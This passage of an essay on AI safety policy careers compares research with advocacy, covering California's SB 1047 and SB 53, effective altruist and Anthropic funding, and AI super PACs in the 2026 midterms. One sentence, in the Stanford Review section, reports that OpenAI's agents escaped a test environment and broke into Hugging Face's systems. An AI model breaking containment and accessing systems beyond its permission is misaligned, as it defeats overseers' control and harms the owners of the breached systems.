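Advocates also need concrete proposals to promote. In 2023 80,000 Hours found that few public proposals were concrete enough for a government to adopt, and Green-Lowe's list of orphaned policies suggests that this was still true two years later. He proposes that 10 or 20 percent of the field draft laws, standards and contracts. So by his account, part of the shortage is of people who can turn an idea into legal text, and a good policy researcher with some legal training could do that without becoming a lobbyist.

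Research can also help advocates choose their message. An advocacy group that relied on instinct could easily spend a year on the wrong one. Social Change Lab, which studies protest and public opinion, ran an experiment with about 3,500 people to see which of eleven harms from AI made them willing to act. Job losses were the harm people raised most readily themselves, but were among the least effective at moving them to act. Extinction resonated least of all, yet reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did.

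More advocates also wouldn't help much if they kept quiet about what worried them. The French author describes about ten organisations that sent a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them took catastrophic risk seriously in private, but the submission named no specific risk because they feared that officials would stop reading. His own think tank declined to sign.

The ratio is also a poor guide to what one more person would achieve. The hour a lobbyist spends with an aide can't be reused, whereas every advocate in the country can use the same report. An efficient field might therefore have many researchers or few, depending on how good the next report is likely to be. Research also doesn't always pass through advocates. Some researchers brief officials themselves or take jobs in government, which puts them at Green-Lowe's step zero. Green-Lowe replies that the 200th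 study of AI risk has little leverage when only 60 advocates can use it. That is persuasive for the 200th general survey of the risks, but less so for the first workable method of checking where exported chips have gone.

### Evidence from outside AI

Economists and political scientists have studied lobbying and the use of research in other fields, though seldom side by side. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, these lobbyists lost a powerful contact but knew as much about policy as before. The revenue they brought in fell by about 24 percent and stayed down.

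*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that when a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to switch to the new committee's subjects. The study also identified a group of experts whom even politicians of the opposing party listened to, but clients paid a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise.

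Both studies measure what clients will pay for rather than success in changing laws, but they cast doubt on the idea that a researcher who switches jobs becomes the kind of advocate Green-Lowe was counting. She arrives with expertise but few contacts. An advocacy group that wants access to Congress may do better to recruit a former legislative director and teach him about AI, as CAIP did with some of its staff.

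Advocates of new laws also start at a disadvantage. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues through Congress and the federal agencies over four years. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten of them, though the changes that did occur were usually substantial. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage, but the side with more money did not reliably win, which is encouraging for small groups. An AI safety lobbyist should expect several years of apparent failure even if she is good at her job, and a funder who judges her after one session of Congress will learn very little.

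The best experimental evidence on whether research affects policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In another, the researchers invited some mayors to a short session about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Their municipalities became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

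That is a large effect for one session, and both sides can cite it, because the mayors responded to evidence but needed somebody to bring it to them. But a reminder letter is cheap, a mayor can order one herself, and no industry spends millions to stop her. A senator considering mandatory tests for AI models is in a very different position. The Brazilian result is a better guide to what might happen when a researcher briefs an agency that already wants to act than to how that senator would respond.

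### California's two bills

The clearest AI case is in California, where state senator Scott Wiener tried twice to regulate the most advanced models. His first bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to test models for safety before release and made them liable for certain harms. Advocates helped it pass the legislature despite fierce industry opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

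Newsom then asked a panel of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend another approach. Wiener introduced a placeholder for his next bill, SB 53, in January 2025, about five months before the panel published its final report. The report recommended, among other things, that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener added the disclosure rules to his bill that summer. Newsom's office mostly stayed out of the negotiations until August, then brokered the final terms. Newsom signed SB 53 in September. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report catastrophic incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

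80,000 Hours tells this story to show what advocates can do, but it also gives the researchers a good deal of credit. The panel supplied a template and, just as usefully, political credibility. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice from experts he had chosen. An equally good report from an independent think tank would not have made a veto awkward in that way.

Advocates were responsible for most of the rest. Without SB 1047 to veto, Newsom would have had little reason to convene the panel. The coalition that had fought for that bill was ready for the second, and its members, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, kept working on it while companies argued over definitions into the final hours. Wiener and his allies also had to make concessions. They limited the bill to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for third-party audits, although the panel's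 report had argued for outside assessment of AI risks. More research would probably not have saved the audits, because the experts already favoured outside scrutiny and the companies had the leverage to resist it.

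## Do party politics and effective altruist money damage the advocates' credibility?

A Senate aide who can't check a claim about AI risk has to decide whether to trust the person making it. Opponents of the AI safety groups argue that she shouldn't, alleging that effective altruist donors secretly coordinate the groups, that the groups' proposals serve the AI company Anthropic, and that the groups have sided with the Democrats. Each accusation has some truth to it, but some groups are much more vulnerable to these accusations than others.

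### Is there a hidden network?

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Coefficient Giving to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked for committees that would help write AI rules. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that fellows answer to the offices that host them.

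Politico documented the money and the placements, but it did not show that any fellow had changed a bill because a funder wanted it changed. Still, Horizon's reply only partly answers the worry, because a funder that helps decide what kind of person gets a salary can have influence without giving orders. The same worry applies to industry funders. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting another programme that placed AI fellows in Senate offices.

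In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to investigate whether Elon Musk was secretly funding its critics. Musk was suing OpenAI, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to stop the company's restructuring. In August a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. According to Calvin, it also demanded private messages about California's SB 53. Encode said that Musk did not fund it, and the subpoena produced no public evidence that he had. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, and the company's head of mission alignment wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

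The Trump administration also attacked effective altruism in September 2026, after several AI company leaders had called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it leads to laws. The movement is an easy target for Republicans because 70 percent of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey.

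In the Fox News article *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) presented Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, as a Democratic megadonor and reported that critics saw a coordinated campaign.

Much of the funding is publicly disclosed. Coefficient Giving's database lists grants to the Center for AI Safety, Horizon, the RAND Corporation, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and 80,000 Hours. Encode discloses on its website that it receives support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and it was among the groups OpenAI subpoenaed. These disclosures are incomplete, especially for 501(c)(4) groups, which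 don't have to name their donors.

The conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review went furthest in presenting such links as a plot. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, looked at a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Encode and another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, gave the letter organisational support. Wang linked Guidelight's two leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, an old forum account, a 2016 conference talk and a donation to a super PAC that Anthropic's money had also reached.

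Those facts show that people in a small field know one another and share donors, but they don't establish the "premeditated effort" that Wang alleges. The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which both companies disclosed themselves. Two non-profits that help with an open letter are coordinating, as any coalition does, and these two did so in public.

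### Does safety advocacy serve Anthropic?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In such a strategy, a rich company uses the cost of following rules to hold back poorer rivals. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) extended the suspicion to non-profits that warn about AI.

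Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards, according to *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups contesting AI policy. Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose fortunes pay for much AI safety work, were both early investors in Anthropic. But Scribner notes that OpenAI also reportedly received effective altruist money, $30 million from Coefficient Giving in 2017.

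The laws that safety groups have won fit the theory poorly. SB 53 binds Anthropic and spares start-ups. It could still give Anthropic a modest advantage over its large rivals, because Anthropic already publishes its safety protocols and loses little when a law requires them to do the same. But an advantage that small hardly suggests a secret campaign.

Critics on the left object more to the donors' power than to particular rules. In the New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, lists Anthropic alongside OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among donors who together gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms (*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*, 2026). The watchdog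 objects to companies using election money to shape their own regulation, an objection that also applies to a company asking for stricter rules.

Other people suspect that the funders are too gentle with the companies. Coefficient Giving has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. CAIP failed to find money for a bill that could block model releases, which fits this suspicion, but CAIP's own mistakes may explain the failure just as well.

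An honest disagreement about strategy can also look like a financial conflict of interest. Advocates are divided over whether to persuade all developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Someone who wants Anthropic in the lead has reason to oppose laws that would slow it down, even without a financial stake in the company.

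Funders would probably support moderate rules that Anthropic can accept whether they are promoting its interests or merely being careful not to hurt them. Support for a transparency law is therefore poor evidence of independence. A better test is whether a group backs measures that would seriously harm Anthropic's interests. ControlAI passes easily because it backs a ban on superintelligence, which would stop much of what Anthropic is trying to do. A group that asks only for disclosure and testing will have a harder time showing that it is independent, even if those are the right policies.

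### The super PACs

Election spending has made advocates look more partisan than lobbying ever did. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Four networks mattered most in the fight over AI in the 2026 midterms:

| Network | Who is behind it | How it treats the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (lighter regulation) | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Backs Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission |
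| Public First (stronger regulation) | Anthropic, its staff and other donors | Backs Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values |
| Guardrails Alliance (stronger regulation) | AI industry employees and teachers' and professors' unions | Opposes candidates close to the industry, mostly Republicans |
| Tomorrow Together (stronger regulation) | Led by Rob Flaherty, from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Opposed only Republicans in the general election |

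Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million and a plan to support friendly politicians in both parties, as Fortune (2025) reported. ARI's president, Brad Carson, then set up Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Carson therefore runs the largest safety lobby and also helps to run an election operation that Anthropic funds. Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, not to ARI, but a Republican aide who meets an ARI lobbyist may not distinguish between the two groups.

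Gage reported that groups on the safety and populist side had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, against $27.9 million by the industry-backed side. The second figure is almost certainly too low, because *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had already put that network's spending at $28.4 million by mid-October. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) found $36.0 million in filings up to 11 November, made up of $27.9 million for candidates and $8.2 million against one, Alex Bores. Gage's count probably left out the spending against Bores. If the $44.4 million is complete, the safety side's lead was about $8 million, half of what Gage's figures imply. PaidForPolitics gives only $26.8 million for stronger regulation, but that covers Public First's committees alone.

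Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Public First's committees spent $15.0 million supporting him, more than half of their spending on candidates, while Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat him. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

### What the midterms showed

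The general election looked like a big win for the safety side. Leading the Future lost its three big bets on competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

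But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. The eleven defeated targets include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people were Republicans. Testing whether the advertisements mattered would require comparing those nine with similar Republicans whom the groups did not target.

Public First spent on both parties for the same cause, so its record comes close to a natural experiment. Gage lists four Democrats and five Republicans it supported in the general election. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Republican it supported, Scott Singer, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which side of the AI debate funded the candidate.

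Overall win rates are no more helpful. PaidForPolitics calculates that 77 percent of Public First's general-election money in decided races backed the winner, against 69 percent for the industry network. Both rates are above the 44 percent for all outside groups in its *Scorecard* (2026). But the 77 percent is based on only $1.1 million, and groups can raise their win rates by spending in safe seats. For example, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026).

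Polls suggest that voters care about AI but are not yet clearly divided over it by party. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people named government corruption, the cost of living and other issues. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local contests. The year before, the Pew Research Center had found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

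Politicians are dividing faster than voters. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertising about tech accountability in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep running these advertisements, and its count includes ones about tech billionaires and electricity bills as well as dangerous AI, but the change is still large. Guardrails Alliance's director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion and that Democrats should step in "boldly".

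Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, had warned against something like this in *Don't Build an AI Safety Movement* (2025). He argued that safety advocates should not try to turn public worry into an organised constituency, because they would struggle to control its demands, opponents would dismiss it as a paid imitation of a grassroots campaign, and the advocates would lose their standing as experts. The midterms support his prediction about controlling the movement's demands. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, but people mostly dislike the centres' effects on the environment and daily life, and blocking one does little to make a model safe. Yet Hashim thinks the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, so public anger may have helped the advocates even though it was mostly about other issues.

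Being seen as a Democratic cause would still hurt the advocates. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future often points out. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats, which would leave them four votes short, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. A lobbyist for a safety group needs Republicans to return her calls, and each campaign against a Republican makes that less likely.

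### What this means for a career

People who choose research can still be tied to the same funders. Coefficient Giving helped fund the launch of CSET and has supported RAND, and in December 2023 Politico ran a critical story about RAND's work on President Biden's AI order that discussed this funder at length. Coefficient Giving has also long been the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. Researchers do have one defence that lobbyists lack, because a sceptic can check a report's data and reasoning without trusting its author. But the sceptic cannot check whether the author chose the questions because of the funder's interests.

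Disclosure works best against the complaint about secrecy. Encode's donor list made the Stanford Review's work easier, but it also meant the paper had found nothing hidden. Safety groups have not always been so open. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises structures that conceal some contributors, which is awkward for people who demand transparency from AI companies. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI-linked super PACs with bland names running advertisements that never mentioned AI, and both of the examples it named, Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values, belong to Public First. Disclosure will not, however, persuade someone who thinks Anthropic should not be paying for elections at all.

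A job applicant should ask who funds the employer, whether it has an affiliated super PAC, and whether it has ever opposed something its largest donor wanted. The answers matter more than whether the job is called research or advocacy.

Nobody has measured how a record of advocacy affects later hiring, but registering as a lobbyist can limit later government work. Under Biden's ethics rules, a political appointee who had been a registered lobbyist in the previous two years needed a waiver to work at an agency she had lobbied. The rules did not apply to career civil servants or to advocates who had never registered, such as an unregistered organiser or press officer. Trump revoked the rules in January 2025, but a later president could bring them back.

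Researchers who move into government can also face opposition over their ties to effective altruism. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a technical AI safety researcher, partly because of his ties to the movement. The government appointed him the next month anyway, but an administration that attacks effective altruism by name might not have.

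Political donations leave a more lasting public record than most jobs do. Federal records show the name and employer of anyone who gives a candidate or committee more than $200, and Curi, in an account of the safety money, names researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research among the donors. An analyst who has never lobbied can therefore have a more partisan public record than a lobbyist who spent three years working with both parties on export controls. For someone who may later want a government post under either party, donating to or working for a super PAC is probably a bigger risk than registering as a lobbyist for a group that deals with both.
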